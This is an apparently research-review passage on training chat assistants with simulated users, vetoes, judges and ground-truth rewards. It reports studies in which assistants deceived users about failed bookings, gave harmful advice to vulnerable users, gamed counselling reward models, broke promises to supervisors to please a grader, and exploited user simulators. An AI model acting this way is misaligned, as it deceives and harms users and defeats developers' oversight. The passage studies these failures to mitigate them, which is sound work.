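The team also had the assistant write out its reasoning before replying, which it had not done in training. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one extreme test, thousands of doctors were certain, according to the notes, that methamphetamine would kill the user, yet the assistant advised against the drug in only one of 20 attempts. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning". They don't treat it as firm evidence of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answer.

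### Safety data and vetoes

One possible remedy is to keep teaching the assistant safe behaviour while it trains on users' ratings. Williams and colleagues mixed in examples from two public safety datasets, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. This improved scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, including with gameable users in therapy talk.

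They also tried a veto, in which GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and removed harmful ones before the assistant could learn from them. One version asked a general question about harm, and another added a long list of principles. A third scored harm from 1 to 5 and removed every conversation that scored above 2. The last version used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Vetoes often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every case, and the benefits of the last two did not add up when they were combined.

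In therapy talk and political questions, the veto model was good at detecting harm, and the conversations it let through were much less problematic than the assistant's typical output. The assistant trained only on these borderline cases but still learned to produce harmful replies consistently.

For example, a veto might remove "go ahead and have a drink" but allow "only you can decide, and you deserve to unwind". If users rate the second reply above a firm suggestion to stop, training pushes the assistant to indulge users, and after training it may send replies more indulgent than any it trained on. The veto only filters the training data, so it doesn't block those replies.

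The veto model missed much of the harm in booking and advice. For booking, it had access to the failed tool calls, and its instructions listed hiding errors from the user as an example of deception. This stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. But the assistant then learned to discourage users from booking at all, which is harder to detect than a false confirmation because a user who has been talked out of a trip may never learn that the tool failed.

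### A veto leaves the reward in place

Adding a veto is different from replacing the reward. The table gives invented scores for three replies to a customer after the booking tool fails.

| Assistant's reply | User's rating | User's rating, with a veto on lies | Reward for reporting the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits that the booking failed | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Claims that the booking succeeded | 9 | Removed | 0 |
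| Questions whether the trip is a good idea | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The veto removes the lie, but the assistant still gets a higher reward for discouraging the trip than for admitting the failure. A veto limits which conversations the assistant can learn from, while the user's rating still determines what it learns from them. To make honesty the best strategy, the veto would have to catch every dishonest reply that users rate above the honest one, and training keeps searching for replies that the veto misses. Replacing the user's rating with a reward that scores the honest reply highest removes the incentive to find those replies, though the assistant may still find errors in the new reward.

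Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, changed the reward itself. In their main training task, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. The program knows the true features of the house, and a language model reports what the buyer believes about them before and after the conversation. Their measure of deception is

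$$D = \frac{1}{n}\big(\lVert \phi - b_n\rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b_0\rVert_1\big),$$

where $\phi$ lists the true features as zeros and ones, $b_0$ and $b_n$ are the buyer's beliefs before the seller's first message and after the last, and $n$ is the number of messages from the seller. The double bars add up the errors over all features. A positive value means that the buyer ended up further from the truth.

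Abdulhai and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with PPO to keep this measure of deception low. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trained seller scored 0.11, compared with 0.42 for the original model and 0.49 for its instruction-tuned version. The paper's headline reduction of 77.6% is relative to the instruction-tuned version. They report no significant loss in task performance, but the task reward was 0.40 for the trained seller and 0.53 for the instruction-tuned model. The scores varied widely between conversations.

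The new reward can still favor a seller who lies, because it measures the buyer's total error across all features. Suppose the buyer starts with a belief of 0.5 in each of five features, for a total error of 2.5. The seller describes four features truthfully and invents the fifth, a garage. If the buyer's error falls to 0.1 on each of the four and rises to 0.9 on the garage, the total drops to 1.3. Like any ground-truth check, the approach also needs known facts, which most therapy conversations don't supply.

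### Were the users built to be exploited?

One objection is that training produced harm because Williams and colleagues prompted the simulated users to reward it. The prompts do make such rewards likely. Gameable therapy users want approval for a harmful habit, and users in the advice setting enjoy the harmful choice and may rate later messages more highly. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this last assumption is unrealistic, as is a booking tool that always fails. They say they aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible settings, not to estimate how often it would.

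Their main reply is that an assistant could learn to target gameable users even if only 2% of users behave like the simulated ones. Some people reward agreement, or rate advice before its consequences appear. Others can't see what the assistant has done, or deliberately reward harmful replies.

This reply is persuasive for therapy talk, where Williams and colleagues tested it. It still assumes that real gameable users resemble each other enough for the assistant to recognise them, and that they reward harm as consistently as prompted simulated users do. The team extends the conclusion to the advice setting without running the mixed experiment there.

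Deception in the booking task doesn't depend on an unusual minority of users, because no customer can see the tool call. The experiment used only a tool that always failed, so it doesn't show how often the tool must fail before the assistant learns to lie. Since the assistant sees every error message, it could in principle learn to lie only after a failure, however rare failures are.

The conversations were also very short. In exploratory runs with up to ten turns, training was unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly beyond what one or two turns had produced. Williams and colleagues attribute this to a weak training method and expect better ones to make long-term manipulation more effective, but their experiments don't show an assistant gradually manipulating a user over a long conversation.

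No real users took part, partly because of cost and partly because testing such advice on people would raise ethical problems. Williams and colleagues instead cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues that used human participants in less dangerous tasks. It found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead the people who check their answers to factual and programming questions.

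### Later tests with more models and different audiences

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, repeated three of the four settings, leaving out booking, with 11 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the models on single replies using GRPO, with five replies to each message. Half the users were gameable, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct supplied the ratings. GPT-4.1-mini measured how much more harmful each assistant was with gameable users than with the others.

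Larger models developed a smaller gap in therapy talk, where the correlation between size and harm was −0.84. They developed a bigger gap in the other two settings, with correlations of +0.81 for advice and +0.72 for politics. The political result depended more on a few individual models.

To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step to resemble therapy talk. Telling the assistant it was a therapy chatbot was enough to remove the link between model size and harm. The correlation approached the one in therapy talk only after they also described vulnerable users explicitly and removed differences in writing style between the two groups. Larger models seem to respond more cautiously to an explicit warning that someone is vulnerable, but they are also better at detecting when a user is seeking approval.

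In therapy conversations, safety training rather than model size protected against harmful behaviour. Two seven-billion-parameter models without safety training became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while the chat versions of the same size showed little or no harmful targeting. The models in the 2024 experiment, by contrast, learned harmful behaviour reliably.

Eshuijs and colleagues cite the training method as one reason for the difference. Suppose one reply in a hundred is harmful. A set of 160 conversations then has an 80% chance of containing at least one harmful reply, and if the user likes that reply, it can end up among the ten that get a thumbs up. A GRPO group of five replies has only a 5% chance of containing one. Training also used only 600 opening messages in total, so longer runs might weaken the protection.

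Predicting which models would turn harmful was difficult. Of seven safety measures, only a sycophancy test was a robust predictor, and only in the advice setting. The models' initial behaviour was also a poor predictor. In therapy talk, the Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all started with no gap between the two kinds of user, but the 4-billion-parameter model ended up more harmful than models with fewer parameters.

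Eshuijs and colleagues also analysed more than 15,000 replies to gameable users. Harmfulness explained 65% of the variation in ratings for political questions, 29% for advice and only 5% for therapy talk. Asking the user questions raised the rating in both advice and therapy. So the prompts left an assistant harmless ways to please these users, except perhaps in politics, where the rating mostly measured agreement with the user.

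El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, did not instruct their simulated audience to reward harm. GPT-4o-mini played 20 personas, each of whom chose between two sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts. The assistant then trained on the winning messages. In one version, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. The study used single messages rather than conversations.

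El and Zou trained two models with both methods and checked for five kinds of harmful content. Harmful content increased in 18 of the 20 comparisons with the original models. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. For example, misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60% when training included the audience's comments. The largest relative increase was in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from 1.66% to 4.79%, but disinformation in Llama's posts fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

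Deception sometimes increased with almost no gain in approval. With the simpler training method, misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, but its win rate against the original model was only 50.08%. The audience may not have been rewarding the false claims themselves.

El and Zou also tested one trained model on people. Participants preferred its sales pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). Training on a simulated audience's approval therefore also increased approval from real readers, at least for Llama's sales pitches. The experiment did not test whether the false claims contributed to that preference.

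### GPT-4o and real users' approval

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

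The update was not a real-world replication of the simulated experiments, because thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were only one of several reward signals and the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably made the problem worse. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account includes an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings, or a claim that the model singled out vulnerable users.

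The warning signs were nevertheless similar. Standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response.

OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process at the time and has since said it would add one. Such a test could catch a model that flatters everyone, but the therapy assistant trained with 2% gameable users passed two sycophancy tests. Finding that kind of behaviour would require checking conversations with the users the model had learned to exploit.

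## Rewards from a separate judge

With a separate judge, the simulated user only talks, and another model scores each message or the whole transcript. If the simulated user gave the rating instead, it could rate a false claim about a booking highly because it can't see the booking system.

The judge may be a general language model that follows a rubric, a written list of criteria. It may also be a reward model, a network that developers train to predict which of two replies people would prefer. Developers can also show the judge information that the user can't see. In the booking task of Williams and colleagues, a judge with access to the tool calls would read the error message and could mark "Your ticket is booked" as false, even if the customer was pleased. Unlike the vetoes in that study, the judge's score would replace the customer's rating as the reward.

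### Scoring a reply by what follows it

An early example is *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), which aims to make assistants work with the user instead of answering each message in isolation. According to Microsoft's account, the assistant tries several replies at a point in a conversation and continues the conversation from each one with a simulated user. A reward model scores the continuations, and training uses these scores to update the assistant.

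The reward has an extrinsic part, which measures how well the conversation accomplishes the task, and an intrinsic part, which measures interactivity and efficiency. Suppose a customer writes, "I need to get to Seattle next week." Asking "Which day, and do you have bags to check?" earns a higher reward than listing five flights if the question tends to lead to the right ticket in fewer messages, even though the list may look more helpful. The efficiency measure also discourages the assistant from asking endless questions to seem interactive.

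*CollabLLM* averaged 18.5% higher task performance than its baselines on three multi-turn tasks, including document writing, and language-model judges rated its interactivity 46.3% higher. In Wu and colleagues' study of 201 people, satisfaction rose by 17.6% and time spent fell by 10.4%. Participants periodically rated their last three exchanges with the writing assistant from 1 to 10. The human results are better evidence than the judges' ratings, because training had rewarded interactivity directly and a high score from another language model could reflect preferences that the judges share.

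### A judge that knows the facts

In Abdulhai and colleagues' house-selling experiment, the scoring program had access to the house's true features, but the buyer did not. The team chose its measure of deception after comparing five. Three have a judge examine the seller's messages one at a time, and the other two track changes in the listener's beliefs. Twenty people rated 60 conversations from four tasks, and the table shows how closely each measure matched their ratings.

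| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Share of messages that the judge calls deceptive | 0.67 |
| Judge's rating of each message, from 1 to 5 | 0.58 |
| Share of messages that contain false information | 0.61 |
| How far the messages move the listener's beliefs | 0.74 |
| How much further from the truth the listener ends up | 0.79 |

Scoring single messages misses deception that builds up over a conversation. A seller whose house has no garage can lead a buyer to expect one without writing a false sentence, by praising the kitchen and the garden and changing the subject whenever the garage comes up. The last measure captures this kind of deception, and Abdulhai and colleagues used it for training. The judge can estimate the buyer's beliefs after every message, but training uses a single penalty for the whole conversation.

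The penalty formula divides the change in the buyer's error by the number of seller messages. If a lie raises the total error by 1, the penalty is 0.5 in a conversation with two seller messages and 0.2 in one with five. A seller who controls the conversation's length could therefore reduce the penalty for a lie by sending more messages.

PPO lowered the deception score to 0.11, further than the other training methods. REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method, reached 0.20, supervised training on a filtered set of conversations reached 0.25, and KTO reached 0.28. Supervised training kept the task reward at 0.52, whereas the PPO seller's task reward fell to 0.40. It is not clear that honesty caused this fall, because a KTO run that trained for task reward alone also ended at 0.40. Instructing a model to be truthful gave erratic results. With that instruction, a 70-billion-parameter Llama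 model scored 0.75 for deception and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 0.33.

Abdulhai and colleagues tested the PPO seller with the same measure they had used to reward it, so its score of 0.11 doesn't show that people would find it equally honest.

### The same judges with different simulated users

The simulated user writes half of the conversation that the judge scores. To test how much that half matters, Suh and colleagues used GRPO to train copies of a three-billion-parameter assistant, changing only the simulated user and keeping the same starting model, two judges and rubric.

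All four simulators used the same 14-billion-parameter model. Three were prompted to role-play users. The first wrote every user message itself, the second began with a real person's opening message, and the third also took on a persona, such as an impatient user. Suh and colleagues made the fourth by fine-tuning the model on the user messages in about 269,000 WildChat conversations.

Suh and colleagues first tested the assistants on WildBench, which contains 1,024 conversations with real users. The assistant writes the last reply in each conversation, and judges check it against a list of about 11 requirements. Because an assistant can learn the biases of the judge that trains it, they used three different judge models for this test. They also had each assistant talk to simulators it had not trained with. The original judges scored these conversations, and Suh and colleagues converted the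 scores to a 0–100 scale. The last column of the table shows scores with a new simulator, which they had fine-tuned on later human conversations.

| Simulator in training | WildBench requirements met | WildBench wins against untrained assistant | Judges' score with first role-player | Judges' score with new fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | 51.1% | – | 68.5 | 61.1 |
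| Role-player | 53.6% | 55.4% | 88.5 | 73.0 |
| Role-player with real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% | 87.6 | 74.7 |
| Role-player with real openings and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% | 87.6 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned on human messages | 61.5% | 68.4% | 88.7 | 82.8 |

All four trained assistants look almost equally good when the first role-player acts as the user. Differences appear when the simulated user behaves more like a person, for instance by withholding information or writing ambiguously, and they grow as the conversation continues. An assistant trained only with cooperative users handles the fine-tuned simulator's follow-up messages less and less well.

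In the study with 283 people, Suh and colleagues randomly assigned each participant one of three kinds of writing, such as a blog post. The participant then chose a topic from a list and worked on it for at least five turns. Two anonymous assistants replied side by side each turn, and the participant picked the better reply. The assistant trained with the first role-player won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, indistinguishable from a tie. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the assistant trained with the role-player.

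The judges raised their score for the role-player's assistant by 20 points, from 68.5 to 88.5, but people did not notice an improvement. Suh and colleagues attribute this to the role-player's unrealistic behaviour. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the same judges still scored the assistant 11.9 points higher than the untrained one when it talked to the new fine-tuned simulator. Part of the improvement may have been in qualities that these two judges reward and people don't care about. The comparison is imperfect because the people worked only on writing tasks, while the simulated conversations covered many topics.

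A larger role-player did not help. When newer models of 14 and 32 billion parameters replaced the third role-player's model, the share of WildBench requirements met was 57.5% and 59.2%, compared with 57.7% before. These differences were not statistically significant in direct comparisons. Increasing the fine-tuned simulator from seven to 32 billion parameters raised the share from 60.7% to 64.8%. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-player writes more fluently but no more like a human user, whereas a larger fine-tuned model imitates people more closely.

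The fine-tuned simulator's advantage over the first role-player was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points, and was not significant in mathematics or coding. Mathematics and coding problems usually have a right answer, so success depends more on solving the problem than on handling the user. A realistic simulated user therefore seems to matter most in open-ended conversations, which are also where developers need a judge.

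### A counsellor that learned to please the reward model

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) used a separate scorer in a setting close to RLVER's. The assistant acts as a counsellor, and another language model, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, plays the patient. Each rollout starts from a real counselling conversation, which the assistant continues with up to four replies, with the simulated patient answering between them.

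The patient gives no score. A reward model evaluates each of the assistant's replies in the context of the conversation so far, and the rollout's reward is the average. The team trained this reward model on pairs of replies with preferences that came from clinical psychologists' annotations. It gives a reply $y$ to a conversation $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and the difference between two scores determines how likely a psychologist is to prefer one reply to the other:

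$$P(y^+ \text{ preferred to } y^-) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))}}$$

If two replies have the same score, the psychologist is equally likely to prefer either, and if one scores 1 point higher, there is about a 73% chance that the psychologist prefers it. On held-out pairs, the model predicted the preference correctly 78.5% of the time.

Baldo and colleagues used MindEval to test whether the counselling had improved. In this benchmark, the assistant talks to simulated patients for ten turns, and a judge rates each conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria, including clinical accuracy, ethical conduct and the relationship with the patient. The MindEval score rose at first during training, then fell while the reward model's score kept rising, a sign that the assistant had started to exploit the reward model.

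The paper shows the multi-turn results only as curves, but it gives exact scores for a similar run in which the assistant wrote one reply to a stored conversation. The table shows the best MindEval score in that run and the averages for the last quarter of training.

| Reward | Best MindEval score | MindEval score late in training | Reward model's score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
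| Reward model with evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |

One trick was to ask the patient two or more things at once. Another was to offer answers to choose from, as in "is it more that you're tired, or that you're worried?" In the single-reply run, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In one conversation, a man said he had met his wife after her dental appointment and they had eaten ice cream. The assistant trained on the reward model alone took this for their first date, asked what she had been like, and then offered to talk about his family or something else.

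None of these habits is necessarily bad in a single reply. A counsellor may have good reason to ask two questions, and starting with "Okay" is harmless until most replies do it. A reward model that scores one conversation at a time can't detect a pattern across thousands. Baldo and colleagues thought multi-turn training might help, since the reward model's input would at least include the assistant's repetitions within a conversation. Multi-turn training didn't prevent the decline, and many of the same habits appeared.

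### Penalties that change during training

The remedy in the same study, which Baldo and colleagues call Dynalize, looks for these patterns while training is under way. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent rollouts with their scores. It looks for undesirable habits in the replies that the reward model favours and writes a description of at most one new habit to penalise. A smaller model then checks every rollout against all the current penalties. The new reward is

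$$r_{\text{new}} = r - \lambda \sum_j h_j,$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $h_j$ is 1 if the assistant shows habit $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. Suppose one reply scores 1.3 but opens with filler and stacks its questions. With two penalties, its reward drops to 0.3, and it loses to a plainer reply with a score of 0.9. The program discards a penalty when no sampled rollout triggers it any more.

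In multi-turn training, each penalty applies at most once per conversation, so an assistant that stacks questions in its first reply is not penalized again for doing so in the next three. Even so, the MindEval score stayed high throughout the multi-turn run with penalties.

In the single-reply run, the assistant trained on the reward model alone showed at least one of the penalised habits in over 90% of its replies, and more than four per reply on average. With the penalties, the average was below two. MindEval scores improved on all five criteria. The largest gain, from 2.52 to 3.66, was in natural, unformulaic communication, which overlaps with what the penalties target. The gain in ethical conduct, from 3.98 to 4.32, is harder to explain by a change of style alone.

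No people took part in these tests. GLM 5.2, the model that wrote the penalties, also played the patients and judged the conversations in MindEval. Baldo and colleagues therefore had two other models judge the same conversations, and the advantage for the penalties was at least as large with both. This makes it unlikely that the advantage arose only because GLM 5.2 favoured responses that followed its own advice. But the penalised habits may not all be bad counselling. Several penalties target restating what the patient has just said, which counsellors often do to show that they have understood.

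Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model itself. They added about 15,000 pairs in which the better reply showed none of the penalised habits and the worse reply showed at least one. The new reward model's accuracy on the test pairs barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%, and training against it produced the same rise and fall in MindEval scores. Most of the resulting habits were new. One was ending a conversation with just "Night.", perhaps because the extra training had taught the reward model to score long replies lower. Stacked questions appeared again, even though the new pairs included examples of them.

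Like any attempt to list bad behaviour, the penalties can address a trick only after the assistant has started using it. However, they act during training, before the trick has spread to most replies. They also require an extra check of every rollout.

### Learning what the grader wants

The counselling assistant could have picked up its habits without representing the reward model, because training reinforced whatever scored well. An assistant might also learn to work out what its grader scores highly and aim for that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Their definition of a grader covers any process that scores a model's output, including a reward model.

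A reward-seeking model is hard to recognise because it behaves like a well-meaning one as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues, a team from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, made two copies of each, and trained the copies on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that demanded honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences.

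In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and then needs the tool to finish a coding task. The version from early in training broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, which widened the gap from 16 to 78 percentage points. In both cases the leadership supposedly wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded, so the late version mostly followed the grader rather than its developers.

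Højmark and colleagues repeated the measurement with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and tested conflicts between the grader's preferences and those of users as well as developers. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more often. Their choices changed much less when users and developers disagreed with each other, which suggests that the models had not simply become more responsive to everyone's wishes. The trend was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

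Training a model to exploit its coding tests had a similar effect. In one style test, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b followed the grader's supposed preference by an average margin of 33 percentage points. The margin was 86 points for a version that another team had trained this way.

These experiments involved no simulated users, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. They suggest that a model might rely on rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat and reason about graders only in tasks that resemble its training. The finding still matters for choosing between coupled and decoupled designs. When the simulated user supplies the reward, pleasing the user and pleasing the grader are the same thing. With a separate judge, the two can conflict, and an assistant that learned to tell them apart might serve users well only in the respects that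 the judge checks.

### Failures a judge removes and failures it keeps

The therapy assistant in Williams and colleagues' study had an incentive to find gullible users. A separate judge can remove that incentive by marking down harmful advice whichever user receives it. With a separate judge, the user's mood also no longer directly affects the score.

This protection depends on what the judge measures. Suppose a simulated user's hidden intent is to hear that selling medication to pay for lottery tickets is a good idea. A judge that scores only how well the assistant met that intent would reward encouragement, just as the user did. To prevent this, the rubric would need standards that don't come from the user, such as honesty or safety.

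The judge reads the assistant's text, so the assistant can still learn phrasings that raise the judge's score, as the counselling experiment shows. The user's mood can also affect the score through the user's replies, as it did with the separate rater of Zhang, Xie and colleagues.

A judge may misread what the user wanted even if the assistant has never tried to exploit it. Gooding and Grefenstette (2025), in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, collected about 2,100 conversations between people and an assistant, each with the person's own satisfaction rating. A language model that read the full transcripts correctly picked the higher-rated of two conversations 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy was 75% for accessibility support, where users often say plainly whether they are satisfied, and 67.5% for brainstorming.

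Gooding and Grefenstette also built a model that used the shape of the conversation instead of the content of the messages. Its inputs included how often the assistant repeated itself, how abruptly the topic changed and how long each side took to respond. It was right 68% of the time, and the two models combined reached 80%, so the transcript alone lacked some information about what people thought of the conversation. Some of that information would be hard to recover in training with simulated users. A person who waits too long for an answer may get annoyed and leave, but a language model playing the user can't respond to the delay unless the program includes it in the input.

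## Rewards checked against ground truth, and what the simulated user can still spoil

For some tasks, nobody has to judge the conversation to assign a reward, because the assistant's work leaves a record that a program can check. The usual template is τ-bench, where a program compares the final database with the correct one. A later version, τ²-bench, revises the retail and airline tasks and adds telecom support, where the customer also has tools.

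The simulated customer still affects whether and how the assistant reaches the right database state, even though it doesn't give the score under this kind of check.

### Building tasks with a known outcome

τ²-bench has too few tasks for large training runs, and people wrote them by hand. *LOGIGEN*, a project at the Chinese company Baidu, generated more than 20,000 similar tasks with three language-model agents. The first agent expands a short description of a business into a policy document and a database that enforces the policy. In a corporate travel system, for example, a flight costing over $1,000 needs a manager's approval. If the assistant tries to issue the ticket without it, the database rejects the change and returns an error.

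The second agent fills the database with records close to the limits, such as a group with one place left. The third acts out a request as both a client who wants something and a consultant who knows the rules, until it finds a series of actions that the database accepts. The resulting database becomes the target, so every target is reachable. The simulated customer's brief describes the client's goal but not the solution.

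To measure how far one state of the database is from another, the program counts the rows that differ:

$$\text{DIFF}(s_a, s_b) = \sum_{T} \big|\,\text{rows}(T, s_a)\ \triangle\ \text{rows}(T, s_b)\,\big|$$

Here $T$ runs over the tables, and $\triangle$ gives the rows that appear in one state but not the other. A changed row counts twice, once for the old version and once for the new. The count excludes timestamps and automatically assigned ID numbers, which can differ between equally correct solutions. The assistant succeeds only if the difference between the final database and the target is zero.

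A success-or-failure reward gives no credit for partial progress, so *LOGIGEN* also defines a proximity score after each turn $t$:

$$P_t = 1 - \frac{\min(\text{DIFF}(s_t, s_{\text{target}}),\ \Delta_0)}{\Delta_0 + \epsilon}$$

$\Delta_0$ is the difference between the starting database and the target, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The reward for a turn is the change in proximity, $r_t = P_t - P_{t-1}$. If the database rejects an action for breaking a rule, the turn gets a fixed penalty of $-\lambda$ instead.

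Suppose the customer in the flight example pays with travel credit. The target then contains a new reservation with one bag and a lower credit balance. The reservation counts as one row and the balance as two, because it changes an existing row, so $\Delta_0 = 3$. The table follows one invented conversation.

| Assistant's action | Rows that differ from the target | Proximity | Turn reward |
|---|---|---|---|
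| Tries to book a class that the rules don't allow | 3 | 0 | −λ |
| Deducts the fare from the credit | 1 | 0.67 | +0.67 |
| Creates the reservation without the bag | 2 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Adds the bag | 0 | 1 | +0.67 |

Apart from the penalty, the turn rewards add up to the final proximity. The assistant can't collect extra reward by undoing a correct step and repeating it, because it loses as much as it regains. But the turn reward depends on the order of the steps. The assistant loses 0.33 here for creating the reservation without the bag, and if the airline's system allowed bags only on existing reservations, it would lose that reward for a necessary step. If the customer hangs up at that point, the assistant fails, although it was one action away from success.

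*LOGIGEN* adds only the negative turn rewards to the GRPO advantage. If a successful conversation has an advantage of +1.73, the helpful actions keep +1.73, but the third action, a mistake that the assistant later corrected, gets +1.40. Training therefore reinforces the mistake less than the helpful actions. This raised test scores for both model sizes, but less for the larger model.

### Gains from imitation and from reinforcement learning

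Before reinforcement learning, the assistants learned to imitate about 3,000 successful conversations by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking. Baidu's team also trained assistants by imitation alone, on 20,000 conversations. The table shows the percentage of τ²-bench tasks each assistant completed.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8 | 40.7 |
| Warm-up on 3,000 conversations | 53.5 | 62.7 |
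| Warm-up, then reinforcement learning | 71.8 | 79.5 |
| Imitation of 20,000 conversations | 72.1 | 77.5 |

More than half of the gain came from the warm-up, which added 22.7 points for the smaller model and 22.0 for the larger one. Reinforcement learning then added 18.3 and 16.8. Imitating 20,000 conversations, with no reinforcement learning, achieved about as much as the two stages combined. The outcome reward therefore replaced about 17,000 demonstrations, but there is little sign that it taught skills that imitation could not. After reinforcement learning, the smaller model did worse on airline tasks than it did after imitating all 20,000 conversations (54.7% against 61.5%), but better on retail tasks (79.5% against 74.1%).

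The database check affected both kinds of training, because the team kept only demonstrations that had reached the target. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in the demonstrations, in reinforcement learning and in these tests, so the results are hard to compare with those of models tested with a different customer, such as GPT-5, which scored 80.0% with GPT-4.1 in that role.

### A predictable customer and a varied one

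The simulated customer's randomness affects training. *LOGIGEN* trained two assistants from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, without a warm-up, and used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer for both. The assistant trained with a nearly deterministic customer (temperature 0.1) earned more reward, and earned it sooner, than the one trained with a customer at temperature 1.0.

That assistant also kept its high scores on τ²-bench when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer. With GPT-4.1 as the customer, its retail score peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then dropped sharply. The assistant trained with the more varied customer earned less reward in training, but its scores with GPT-4.1 stayed level or improved and eventually passed the first assistant's. The paper presents these results as curves, without exact scores.

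Baidu's team calls the problem "user-simulator hacking" and suggests that the assistant learned phrasings that draw hints or favourable replies from DeepSeek-V3.2. The curves fit this explanation, but ordinary overfitting would also produce them. For example, an assistant might learn that the simulated customer always gives an order number in its second message, and stop asking for it. It would succeed legitimately in training but fail with a customer who gives the number only when asked. The higher training reward is also weak evidence of exploitation, because a predictable partner makes almost any task easier to learn.

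To distinguish the two explanations, someone would have to read the successful conversations and count how many relied on information the customer should have withheld. The paper doesn't report this count or give an example of the supposed hacking. The experiment is good evidence that the assistant came to depend on one simulator, but exploitation is only one possible reason.

Not every assistant becomes dependent in this way. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, trained two assistants on τ²-bench's retail tasks, one with a customer simulated by a 20-billion-parameter model and the other with a customer simulated by a 120-billion-parameter model, then tested each assistant with both customers. Halfway through training, each assistant beat the other when tested with the customer it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. By the end, these advantages had disappeared,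 and all the differences were small compared with the variation between repeated tests. But the training lasted only 40 steps, far fewer than it took for the decline to begin in Baidu's experiment, and the two customer models came from the same family.

### Correct outcomes from customers who broke their brief

Zheng and colleagues, who built the agenda-based simulator ARGUS, examined successful conversations for mistakes by the simulated user. They call a success *illusory* if the assistant reached the right final state but the simulated user failed at least one of 12 behavioural checks. For five other simulators, between 48.1% and 60.6% of successes were illusory, compared with 33.6% for ARGUS.

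Larger models simulated customers better but did not eliminate illusory successes. When a 235-billion-parameter model played the customer, 20.6% of successes were still illusory with ARGUS, compared with more than 40% with each of the other simulators.

In one case, a simulated customer wanted two train tickets from Cambridge to Bishops Stortford. Its instructions were to ask for trains after 23:30 and, if there were none, to ask again without a time limit. If that search returned too many trains, the customer was supposed to request departures after 05:28 and then choose the earliest arrival. The search returned ten trains. The customer didn't ask for the narrower search and told the assistant to book the 05:29 train from the list. The booking was correct, but the assistant never had to carry out the narrower search.

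In another case, the customer was supposed to ask for expensive hotels in the city centre, and to ask for the cheapest of these only if several were left. Instead, the customer chose the cheaper of the two hotels on offer, which happened to be the right one.

The assistant did nothing wrong in either conversation, but training would still reward whatever the assistant said before the customer took the shortcut. If some phrasings lead to shortcuts more often than others, training will make those phrasings more common. Suppose a neutral question leads to a correct booking in 40% of conversations with both simulated and real customers. A vaguer question also works 40% of the time with real customers, but it prompts the simulated customer to make the choice itself, which raises success in simulation to 60%. Training would favour the vaguer question even though it works no better with real customers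 and the database check scores every conversation correctly.

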